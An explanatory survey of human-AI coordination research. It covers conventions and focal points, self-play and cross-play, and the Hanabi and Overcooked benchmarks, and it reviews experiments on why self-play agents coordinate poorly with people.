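# Following conventions versus individually optimal play in human-AI coordination experiments

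## Coordination problems, conventions and the two test games

Human-AI coordination is the study of how an artificial agent and a person can do a task together when both want the same result. Researchers often use cooperative games, which give each team a score. They have repeatedly found that an agent can score close to the maximum with a copy of itself and still do badly with a person.

Such an agent may have developed private ways of signalling and dividing up work that its copy shares but the person does not. If so, agents that follow predictable conventions should coordinate better with people than agents that pursue their own optimum. But the poor scores could also arise because the person steers the game into situations that never came up in training, the agent models its partner poorly, or the agent lacks skill. Distinguishing these explanations requires precise terms.

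### Games with one score for everyone

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score, so no one gains from another's mistake. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for everything it may have observed. If two players use policies π1 and π2, J(π1, π2) is their expected score, which is the average they would reach over very many randomly dealt games. This score depends on both policies, so neither has a score on its own.

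Suppose two friends want to meet for dinner, cannot call each other, and like two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, equally well. Both get 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, so J(Luigi's, Luigi's) and J(Fabio's, Fabio's) are 1 and the two mixed cases are 0. Whether "go to Luigi's" is a good policy therefore depends on the other friend's policy.

Coordination matters less in competitive games. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can follow its half of any equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither side gains by departing alone) and keep the same guaranteed result. An opponent's mistakes can only help that player. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares competitive and cooperative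 play using two small game trees. In the competitive game, an agent plans for a payoff of 3, but the person errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a payoff of 8 that needs the person's help, but the person takes the other branch and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

### What makes a regularity a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists its clauses. Take driving on the right. It is a convention among a country's drivers if:

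1. everyone does it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to do it;
3. all have roughly the same preferences about who drives where;
4. everyone prefers that all drive on the right, provided that all but one at least already do;
5. everyone would likewise prefer that all drive on the left, if all but one at least did that.

Lewis adds that these facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The fourth clause explains why a convention lasts without enforcement, since a lone driver on the left causes a crash, and the fifth makes the convention arbitrary. The definition doesn't require a convention to be the best one available, so a group can be stuck with a mediocre convention that no member would gain by abandoning on their own.

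Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of this definition. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists, as in his example of an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Cailin O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees, so almost everything people do is a little conventional. Both objections matter when one of the players is a program. A trained neural network probably does not have common knowledge of anything, and Bard and colleagues call a learned policy's "conventions" a convenient abstraction, because the agents they trained never encode any explicitly. Under a weaker definition that fits both programs and people, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem, that each player does best to follow if the others do, and that could have been different.

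Unlike a rule of the game, a convention can be broken legally, though the partner will probably misread the move. A convention also differs from a habit. Someone who always discards their oldest card has a habit, regardless of how the partner interprets it. The habit becomes part of a convention only when the partner starts to rely on it and the player has reason to keep it up for the partner's sake.

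Focal points are harder to separate from conventions. A focal point is an option that stands out to all the players as the obvious choice before any regularity exists between them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) tested such problems on informal samples. In one problem, two players had to name the same side of a coin to be paid anything, although one would earn more from heads and the other from tails. Heads was the choice of 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other. Pairs drawn at random from those answers would match about 58% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Players did far better when three of them had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Of 40 people, 33 wrote ABC, and random trios from that sample would agree on it about 55% of the time, whereas blind guessing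 would produce agreement one time in 36.

Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling also asked people where they would meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement, and a large share answered the information desk at Grand Central Station. In a 2005 interview with Region Focus, he attributed this to who the respondents were, as many were Yale students in the 1950s.

A focal point can differ from the option people would pick if they had no partner to match. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied coordination problems like Schelling's under controlled conditions. People who had to choose the same whole number as a partner tended to choose 1, but 1 was not the most common answer among people asked to name any number. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) recount that result and compare explanations for such choices. Their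 own experiments support "team reasoning", in which each player asks what the pair should do and then does their part, though some subjects behaved in ways that none of the tested theories explains.

A focal point can start a convention, and an old convention can make an option focal. Schelling, for example, thought people chose heads over tails because of "some kind of conventional priority". But a convention is a standing pattern, whereas two strangers can use a focal point once and never meet again.

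### Training partners and test partners

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In training, one learning process controls both players and searches for the pair of policies that maximises J(π1, π2). In the restaurant problem, some runs will settle on Luigi's and others on Fabio's, and every run ends with a perfect score of 1.

Cross-play tests an agent with partners trained separately, usually by the same method. If half the runs settle on Luigi's and half on Fabio's, agents paired at random across runs meet only half the time and average 0.5, a problem that their self-play scores don't show.

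*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) treats the cross-play problem as a design question. In this setting, called zero-shot coordination, several designers must build agents for cooperative games that they cannot foresee. The designers may agree beforehand on a general learning method, but not on a strategy for any particular game, and their agents first meet with their policies already fixed. The paper gives the example of cars from different manufacturers in an unfamiliar traffic situation. It also assumes that the agents share no meaningful labels for actions, which rules out focal points like Grand Central.

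Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates of any origin. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set it as a challenge for the field, compared it to a pick-up game of soccer among strangers, and proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents. An evaluator repeatedly draws a competent team from a pool, replaces one randomly chosen member with each candidate in turn, and records the team's scores. The candidate with the higher total over many draws is the better teammate for that pool.

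Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork differ in who the partner is and when the agent may learn. In zero-shot coordination, the partner comes from a designer who was solving the same problem, and the agent stops learning before the two meet. In ad hoc teamwork, the teammate may be an old program that nobody can now change, or a player unaware of being on a team, and most of the agent's task is to find out what the teammate can do and adjust to it. Bard and colleagues' version for Hanabi lets the agent study ten recorded games of its new teammates before playing with them.

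By these definitions a person is an ad hoc teammate, since the designers' learning method didn't produce that person. Hu and colleagues mention humans among the novel partners they have in mind. But agents trained with the same method could coordinate perfectly with one another at first meeting and still fail to coordinate with a person, so a high cross-play score is at most indirect evidence of how well they would play with people.

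### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four in games with four or five. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

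On each turn a player does one of three things.

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank to a teammate and points out all the cards in that teammate's hand that match. At least one card must match. A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it is the next card of its colour, it joins the stack, and completing a stack recovers a token. If it does not fit, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

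The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when every player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

Researchers disagree about what a team scores when it loses its third life. Under the published rules, it scores zero. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, call this strict scoring, as opposed to partial scoring, which counts the cards the team successfully played. A team that fails after successfully playing 18 cards therefore scores 0 or 18, depending on the paper. Bard and colleagues found that the choice matters considerably when unfamiliar agents play together but may matter little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other. Scores from papers that use different scoring methods are not comparable.

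Bard and colleagues calculate that a team has enough tokens for at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good teams therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose Ben holds a red 1, which can be played now, and a yellow 1, which cannot. Ada points to the red card and says "red". From the hint alone, Ben knows the card's colour but not its rank, and if no other red card is visible, the chance that it is a 1 is only three in ten. But Ada would be unlikely to use a token on a card that can't be played now, so Ben plays it. Ben may also suspect that Ada named the colour rather than the rank because another card in the hand is a 1 that can't be played.

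Ben worked this out by assuming that Ada meant to be helpful. A more advanced move, the finesse, shows the limit of such reasoning. In a three-player game, the red stack is empty, the only playable 2 is the white one, and Cy, who plays after Ben, holds a red 2. Ada tells Cy "that is a 2". Cy will assume it is the white 2 and play it, which would lose a life if the red stack were still empty. Ben sees this and concludes that the only sensible reason for Ada's hint is that he holds the red 1 and should play it first. The hint gets two cards played for one token. But Ben cannot infer which of his five unseen cards is the red 1, so players rely on a convention, for instance that it is always the most recently drawn card.

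Programs can settle on conventions with no such reasoning behind them. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, whatever its colour. Bard and colleagues examined agents from separate runs of one learning algorithm and found that one used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. In their two-player cross-play test, agents averaged 20 points or more when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped sharply, some to almost zero, when they were paired with each other.

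### Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together, and researchers use a simplified version built by Carroll and colleagues. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every timestep, a cook can step in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front to pick something up or put it down. In the original experiments, a round lasted 400 timesteps.

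The five original layouts require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room, the cooks work in a tight space and easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook has a shorter way to the pots and the other has a shorter way to the serving counter, so a good pair divides the work accordingly. In Coordination Ring, both cooks must travel around a loop without blocking each other, and choosing between clockwise and anticlockwise is much like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that they cannot collide, but neither can make and serve a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, the obvious plan is to carry onions the long way round. Passing them across the counter is better, but it works only if the other cook is there to take them.

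### What the two games test and what they leave out

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi because it combines a shared goal with hidden information, and players can signal to each other only by using up a move. It is also quick to simulate, and many people already play it online. Some of them have written guides to their conventions, so researchers can compare human conventions with those of programs. Carroll and colleagues wrote their own environment because existing ones had not been designed to make coordination hard. They wanted it to be difficult both to plan who does what and to move without getting in each other's way.

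Overcooked players can see the whole kitchen, so their conventions concern who does which job and who gives way. Hanabi involves hidden information, turns and no movement, and its conventions are mostly about what a signal means. The standard Hanabi software also keeps track of past hints for the agent, whereas human players have to remember them. It leaves out the glances and hesitations that people at a table learn a good deal from. In the standard forms of both games, partners can't discuss a plan and have no conflict of interest.

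In Overcooked layouts other than Forced Coordination, a fast cook can make and deliver soup more or less alone. A team's score in these layouts therefore depends on both how well the partners coordinate and how well each one cooks, and an agent may raise the score with a human partner by skill alone.

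## What it means for a policy to be optimal when a partner is involved

A policy has no score without a partner, so saying that an agent plays optimally is incomplete. Work on human-AI coordination completes the statement in three ways. Let h be the policy a particular person actually follows, and g the policy the agent's designer assumes that person follows.

- The joint optimum is the pair of policies with the highest score when both players carry out their parts. Finding it means maximising J(π1, π2) over both policies at once.
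- The best response to the actual partner maximises J(π, h). The designer can vary only the agent's policy π, and the person stays as they are.
- The best response to an assumed partner maximises J(π, g). An agent that plays it is unilaterally optimal: it has the best policy for the partner its designer had in mind, without any agreement with the partner it meets.

The assumption g can also cover a range of partners. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) define the best response to a population as the policy with the highest average score over partners drawn from it with equal probability. They point out that this policy may do worse with any one partner than a policy specialised for that partner, because it has to work out who its partner is during the game.

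Self-play aims to find the joint optimum, the pair of policies that scores highest together. Each policy in that pair is a best response to the other, since otherwise changing it would raise the score. A designer who pairs one of these policies with a person is therefore implicitly assuming that the person will play the other, because the search optimized the policy for that partner.

Carroll and colleagues measured a version of all three in Overcooked with a human proxy, which is a policy built from human data that stands in for a person. They recorded the scores of self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, of an agent trained with the same proxy used in the test (their "gold standard"), and of an agent trained with a separate model of human play. The gold standard was lower than the self-play scores because the proxy plays imperfectly, which limits what any partner can achieve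 with it. So when an agent scores less with a person than with its copy, part of the shortfall would remain even if the agent were the ideal partner for that person, and only the rest is due to the agent's policy.

### A choice between 10 and 8

Suppose a person and an AI agent each choose method A or method B for a job, without communicating. The team gets 10 points if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If the person chooses B with probability q, the agent's expected score is 10(1 − q) for choosing A and 8q for choosing B. B is the better choice when 8q > 10(1 − q), or q > 5/9 (about 0.56).

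| Chance that the person chooses B | Agent expects from A | Agent expects from B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.8 | B |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7.2 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | B |

Self-play compares the pairs (A, A), (B, B) and the two mismatches, and selects (A, A) because it scores highest. This comparison doesn't depend on q, so the answer is A however often the person chooses B. The self-play agent scores a perfect 10 with its own copy, but with a person who chooses B nine times in ten it averages 1, when choosing B would average 7.2.

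This is the goal of self-play, but real training runs can miss it. Hu and colleagues note that self-play may settle on an inefficient equilibrium, here (B, B). If both copies share one policy that starts out choosing B more than 5/9 of the time, and training improves it in small steps, it will drift towards B. That outcome depends on where training started and not on the person, so an agent that comes to match a B-player this way does so by luck.

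An agent that acts on an estimate of q only needs the estimate to be on the right side of 5/9. It loses nothing by estimating 0.6 for someone whose true figure is 0.95, and a wrong choice when q is really 0.6 loses only 0.8 points. The agent loses the most when it is confidently wrong about a predictable person, which is the position of a self-play agent facing someone with a settled habit.

The best response can also differ from what the person does. If the person chooses B 60% of the time, an agent that always chooses B averages 4.8 points, while one that randomly chooses B 60% of the time averages 4.48.

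Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually all experimental subjects choose A, the option that pays more. Standard game theory can't explain why. A player has reason to choose A only if they expect the other player to choose it, but the other player is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular. Assuming that the players care about each other doesn't help, because their payoffs are already identical.

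Gold and Colman favour team reasoning as the solution, since (A, A) is plainly best for the pair. This works if it is common knowledge that both players reason that way. Self-play also searches for the best pair of strategies and then gives the agent one of them, but it assumes this common knowledge. The assumption may well hold among strangers who can both see the two options, and then a self-play agent would do fine in this game. It fails when people are used to playing B or have never noticed that A exists. People could easily miss A in a game like Hanabi, where it might be an elaborate code that a program worked out over millions of deals.

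### Why a partner's surprises cost more than an opponent's

In Carroll and colleagues' two game trees, a person's error helps the agent in the competitive game and hurts it in the cooperative one, which illustrates a general rule. Take an equilibrium (π1\*, π2\*) of a two-player zero-sum game, and call its value to the agent v. Since π2\* is a best response to π1\*, the opponent can't push the agent below v by switching to another policy. Hence J(π1\*, π2) ≥ v for every opponent policy π2.

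Let v be the value of the joint optimum (π1\*, π2\*) in a common-payoff game. No pair of policies scores higher, so J(π1\*, π2) ≤ v for every π2. A partner who plays an unexpected policy therefore leaves the agent with at most the value it planned for, whereas an opponent who does so leaves it with at least that value.

Carroll and colleagues also give a kitchen example of this. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the most efficient plan is for the person to turn back and add the onion while the agent serves the soup. But the person seems to be reaching for a dish. An agent that expects the efficient plan will also go to get a dish, leaving no one to add the onion.

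The rule explains why beating people at chess or Go is weak evidence that a program will play well with them. Teams that mixed people and programs had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that this may have been due to the programs' individual skill, since a strong enough player can help a team win without coordinating much.

### The claim as an argument

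The claim that an agent should follow the person's convention, even where its own joint optimum would pay more, rests on four premises.

1. The score depends on the two players matching.
2. The person will not switch to the agent's way in time.
3. The agent cannot settle the matter by communicating.
4. The person's convention is not much worse than the alternative.

If all four hold, following the convention gives the higher score. Each can fail, and the 10-versus-8 game shows what happens then.

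The convention matters less when a mismatch still earns points. If a mismatch earns m points instead of 0, the agent should choose B only when q exceeds (10 − m)/(18 − 2m). With m = 6, that threshold is 2/3, and an agent that keeps playing A with a partner committed to B loses 2 points a round instead of 8. Once m reaches 8, the agent has nothing to gain from B however the person plays. Overcooked layouts in which one fast cook can run most of the kitchen come close to this case.

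The second premise is about time. Suppose the person starts with B but switches permanently to A after k mismatched rounds out of T. Insisting on A earns 10(T − k) and going along with B earns 8T, so insisting earns more if k is less than a fifth of T. The person would have to switch after one mismatch in a ten-round game, but could take up to nineteen in a hundred-round game. Carroll and colleagues saw that people do adapt to the agents they play with, but an agent can learn to exploit this only if it trains with partners who can change. Sriraman and colleagues argue that an agent trained only with partners who never change will defer to a partner's convention however poor it is.

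Communication would usually solve the problem. The economist Robert Aumann argued that talk before a game can be worthless. As Gold and Colman recount his reasoning, in some games a player wants the other to choose a certain option regardless of what they plan to do themselves, so a promise to choose it too carries no information. In Hi-Lo, however, an agent that meant to choose B would want the person to choose B as well and would have no reason to announce A, so the person can believe an announcement of A. Hanabi and Overcooked satisfy the third premise by design, since neither lets the partners discuss a plan. Players who can talk still rely on a convention, their shared language.

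The fourth premise matters less than it may seem. If B is worth b points instead of 8, B is the better choice only when the person chooses it with probability above 10/(10 + b), so a worse convention requires a more reliable partner. But with a person who chooses B nine times in ten, B remains the better choice as long as it is worth more than about 1.1. Even a bad convention is worth following if the person is sure to follow it and will not change. The quality of the convention matters much more when the second premise is also doubtful. If B is worth only 4, insisting on A over ten rounds earns more than following B, even if the person takes five rounds to switch.

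None of the four premises covers how the agent learns the person's convention, and trying to follow that convention doesn't help if the agent follows the wrong one.

### Following a convention is already a best response

The argument also faces a more basic objection, which is that following a convention and playing optimally do not conflict. When the person is nearly certain to choose B, choosing B is both the conventional thing to do and the choice with the highest expected score. The same holds for conventions in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes a convention in Lewis's sense as a special case of Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by departing alone. Anyone who follows a convention that the others follow is therefore already playing a best response, and a player who expects to score higher by departing from it has wrong beliefs about the partner.

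Hu and colleagues concede in passing that if designers could accurately predict what people will do in any situation, coordinating with people would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. The agents that lose the comparison also have conventions. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), self-play policies acquire regularities of just the kind Lewis described. An agent that fails with a person plays as though the person shared its convention, when they don't.

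The person's policy h already contains the way they react to familiar and unfamiliar behaviour, because a policy covers everything a player may have observed, including what the partner has done so far. A best response to h therefore takes those reactions into account. Even if people behave more predictably when an agent acts in a familiar way, this doesn't create a contrast between following conventions and playing optimally. The reactions are hard to model in practice, because a designer who builds g from recordings of people playing with people will have few examples of how anyone reacts to a strange agent.

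The objection is correct, and it makes the claim under test more modest. Best-response reasoning requires a belief about the partner, and the Hi-Lo circle shows that payoffs and standard assumptions about rationality may not provide one, whereas a known convention does. The claim becomes that an agent can predict a person's actions better from human conventions than by assuming the person will play the other half of a joint optimum. This is an empirical claim, and it could be false for players who know no common convention or follow theirs carelessly. It could also be true but unimportant if an agent can predict people just as well from raw data, without any notion of a convention.

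A correct belief about the partner also doesn't guarantee a good score, because an agent may know exactly what its partner is about to do and still lack the skill to use that knowledge.

### Predicting a convention and treating it as binding

On an ordinary day, nobody could tell apart two drivers who keep to the right for different reasons. One does it because she expects oncoming traffic to do the same, and she would change sides if she expected otherwise. The other does it because it is the rule, and he doesn't reconsider it as he drives.

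The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of the second driver's attitude in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), although he was writing about the authority of laws and governments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz holds that an authority's directives are pre-emptive reasons. A pre-emptive reason combines a reason to do something with a second-order reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against doing it. It replaces those considerations in the person's deliberation, whereas an ordinary strong reason would outweigh them. For example, a manager's instruction may exclude an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but not the fact that the assigned task is dangerous.

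Raz justifies reasoning this way on the grounds that people sometimes comply better with the reasons they already have by accepting a directive as binding than by weighing those reasons themselves. McBride (2011), *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, gives the example of a legislator who tells drivers which side of the road to use. A convention has no legislator, but the same justification would apply if following the convention worked better than judging each case afresh.

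Philosophers disagree about whether coordination needs reasons of this sort. Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*, argues that a directive matters in coordination because of its causal effect, which is to make one option stand out. Regan adds that Raz himself lets people ignore a coordinating practice that fails to catch on. On this view, the first driver's understanding is complete. Margaret Gilbert, by contrast, objects that conventions also concern what people should do, which Lewis's definition leaves out. Guala, in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, likewise concludes that Lewis's account, which makes conventions intrinsically non-normative, misses important aspects of real ones.

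The two attitudes lead to different actions when a partner seems to be leaving the convention. Suppose the players of the 10-versus-8 game press buttons in view of each other, the convention is B, and the person follows it in 90 rounds out of 100. In this round the person's hand drifts towards A. From its records, the agent estimates that this happens in one of every ten rounds in which the person ends up pressing B and in nine of every ten in which they press A. That makes 9 drifting rounds of each kind per hundred, so the chance of B has fallen to a half, below the 5/9 threshold for pressing B. An agent that follows the convention only as a prediction now presses A, for an expected 5 points, while one that treats the convention as pre-emptive ignores the drift and presses B, for an expected 4 points.

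So the predictor does better if its records are right. Suppose the hand actually drifts in three of every ten B rounds. Then 27 of the 36 drifting rounds per hundred end in B, and in those 36 rounds pressing B is worth an average of 6 points, against 2.5 for A. The predictor relies on its faulty records and presses A, losing an average of 3.5 points per drifting round, so the agent that ignores the hand scores higher. Raz's justification depends on cases like this one, where the rule is more reliable than the judgement it replaces.

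Critics have called it irrational to ignore the facts of the particular case. Raz answers that one should make exceptions only in clear cases. If the person has already pressed A, the case is clear and both agents should press A too. The two agents act differently only while the evidence is doubtful.

An agent trained only for score can behave as if it held the second attitude. If hands drift for no particular reason in the training games, reacting to them loses points, so training will tend to produce an agent that sticks with B while its partner wavers. But Raz's exclusion concerns which considerations someone acts on, and a policy only links observations to actions. One program might leave the drifting hand out of its calculation, while another might include it and always choose the same button as the first. Their scores would be identical, so training on score gives no reason to expect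 the first program rather than the second.

A designer can come closer by building the convention in, either as a fixed rule or through a penalty for each departure. The designer then weighs the considerations in advance, and an agent with a fixed rule cannot reconsider them during play. An agent with a penalty can still depart from the convention when the gain is large enough, but it no longer maximises the team's score alone. Tests can distinguish either agent from an agent that just predicts its partner well only if they include partners who sometimes break the convention.

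## Overcooked: why agents trained with themselves do badly with people

If an agent does badly with people because it plays as if they were copies of itself, training it with a model that imitates people should help. Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2019, and researchers still use the five kitchens they built and the human games they recorded.

### Training with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded incomplete games and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games for each layout. They split these at random into two groups and trained a separate policy on each by behavioural cloning. One clone became a training partner for agents, and the other served as the human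 proxy in tests. If the same clone had done both jobs, an agent could have scored well by exploiting quirks that no person shares.

The clones were crude. They used 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion. They sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them move at random after three timesteps in one place. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with themselves did about as well as an average person, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they did much worse.

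The study compared five main kinds of agent:

- an agent trained in self-play;
- an agent from population-based training, in which three agents practise in every pairing and a modified copy of the best regularly replaces the worst;
- a planner that works out the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, and makes a new plan once it sees what its partner did;
- an agent trained by reinforcement learning as a best response to the training clone;
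- the training clone itself.

When the clone-trained agent practised with a competent clone from the start, it tended to let the clone earn all the points and never learned to cook well. In every layout except Forced Coordination, Carroll and colleagues therefore started its training in self-play and phased in the clone.

### Scores with the proxy and with people

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves but much lower with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the clone. The clone-trained agent outscored both with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard, the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

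Some layouts give weaker evidence than others. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the proxy imitated people poorly, so doing well with it shows less about playing with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the result depended heavily on which of the two cooks the agent controlled. In one role, a team that included the proxy outscored a pair of self-play agents, which suggests that the self-play agents had never learned the other cook's job properly.

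Planning was practical in only two layouts. Two planners together did better than two self-play agents, but a planner paired with the proxy fell far below the gold standard. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the planner acted as if its partner would waste no steps. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did well. One that treated the training clone, a roughly correct model of the proxy, as exact often did much worse, since both partners acted deterministically and could repeat the same few moves until the round ended.

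The clone-trained agent again did best with real people, though by a smaller margin. Each of 60 participants played all five layouts with one of three agents: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. The type of agent affected the score (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). Participants playing with the clone-trained agent scored higher than those playing with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01).

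The evidence for an advantage over self-play depends on which games are counted. Participants knew that their partner was a program, and many seemed to be testing it instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games because the person was uncooperative or idle or the recording was too short. When they included the uncooperative games, the difference from self-play just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06), but the difference from population-based training remained significant.

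The clone-trained agent led in three layouts and was about level with the better of its rivals in the other two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one role in Asymmetric Advantages, it scored higher with a person than two people scored together. It did worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where it had trained with a poor imitation of people.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect shrank with real people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always takes one route to the serving counter, even when someone is standing in the way. A person soon learns to keep clear, but the proxy never does. Adaptation helps self-play agents most because they have the odd habits that people need to work around. The training clone was also probably more like the proxy, which was made the same way, than like any real person.

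Even so, the clones predicted people's moves in these games fairly well. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted them badly and were the most prone to confident errors. This supports the idea that such agents fail because they expect their partners to play differently from how people do.

In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents learned to use only the top pot. People used both, so the agent would wait for the person to deliver soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected movement in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the two would collide repeatedly until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when fetching soup but tended to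 adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues offer these as informal observations and did not count how often they happened.

### Incompatible conventions or unfamiliar states

Both episodes may be clashes of convention, but the agents may also have been in situations they never met in training. Suppose an agent has always gone clockwise with its copy and now meets a person coming the other way. If it is able to step aside but expects the person to do so, the two have incompatible conventions. If it has never faced another cook in that corridor, its neural network has no training for the situation, and its next move is close to arbitrary. Practice in such situations would fix the second problem even if the agent learned nothing about what people usually do.

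Carroll and colleagues recognized that clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with a clone takes an agent into more situations, and this alone might explain the better scores. They thought this unlikely because population-based training, which should also make agents more robust, did no better than self-play, and because planners, which can handle any situation, still did badly. The first reason is weak, because a population of three agents with the same network design may offer little variety. The planner is better evidence, since it shows that a wrong expectation about the partner can greatly lower a score even when no situation is unfamiliar. But much of the planner's error was about how fast its partner would move, which is hardly a convention.

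*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. They need no convention, because Bob can always guess correctly whichever button Alice presses. Yet self-play agents from ten separate runs failed with one another, because each Bob had only learned about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with the Alices from all ten runs. Poor cross-play therefore does not prove that two agents have different conventions.

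Gessler and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in Overcooked. They played with the agents from Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration and found that leaving plates on several counters in Cramped Room was enough to disrupt their play. Some agents stood in a corner and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down, behavior that no convention explains. The clone-trained agent had this kind of trouble too.

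To measure the effect, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten in self-play with varied starting points. For the second group, they had every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state of those games, and started each agent's training rounds from randomly chosen saved states. They refreshed the saved states repeatedly during training. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, but it met the situations that unfamiliar partners create.

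| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

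Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mostly from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The scores on Forced Coordination clearly support them. Across the three layouts with a real gap, the total gap falls by a little more than half, from 283 points to 123. Coordination Ring keeps the largest gap, as one would expect if part of the trouble there is that each pair chooses a direction arbitrarily.

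The remaining gap is only a rough measure of incompatible conventions. It may overstate them because the store cannot contain every state that a new partner might produce. It may also understate them because all ten agents practised from the same store, which could have made their habits more compatible even though they never trained together.

The size of the gap also varies between studies. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also trained ten self-play agents per layout and found gaps of 246 points in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination, 126 in Counter Circuit and 66 in Cramped Room. In most layouts, their agents scored about as well with their own copies as the original agents did, so low skill does not explain the difference. Kang, Lee and colleagues did not try varied starting points, so it is unknown how much of these larger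 gaps that would close.

In theory, conventions should matter less in these kitchens than in Hanabi, because both cooks see everything. Each can work out the best joint plans from the current state and carry out its part of one. Gessler and colleagues point out that the cooks fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. This can happen when they head towards each other in a narrow corridor, but most moments in a kitchen don't involve such a clash.

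### Conventions that separate runs share

Cross-play between programs can also fail to reveal a mismatch with people. In the table, self-play agents lose nothing in Asymmetric Advantages when paired with agents from other training runs. But in the same layout, Carroll and colleagues watched agents wait at one pot while people used the other. If every training run settles on the top pot, the agents will get perfect cross-play scores but still ignore the other pot when they play with a person.

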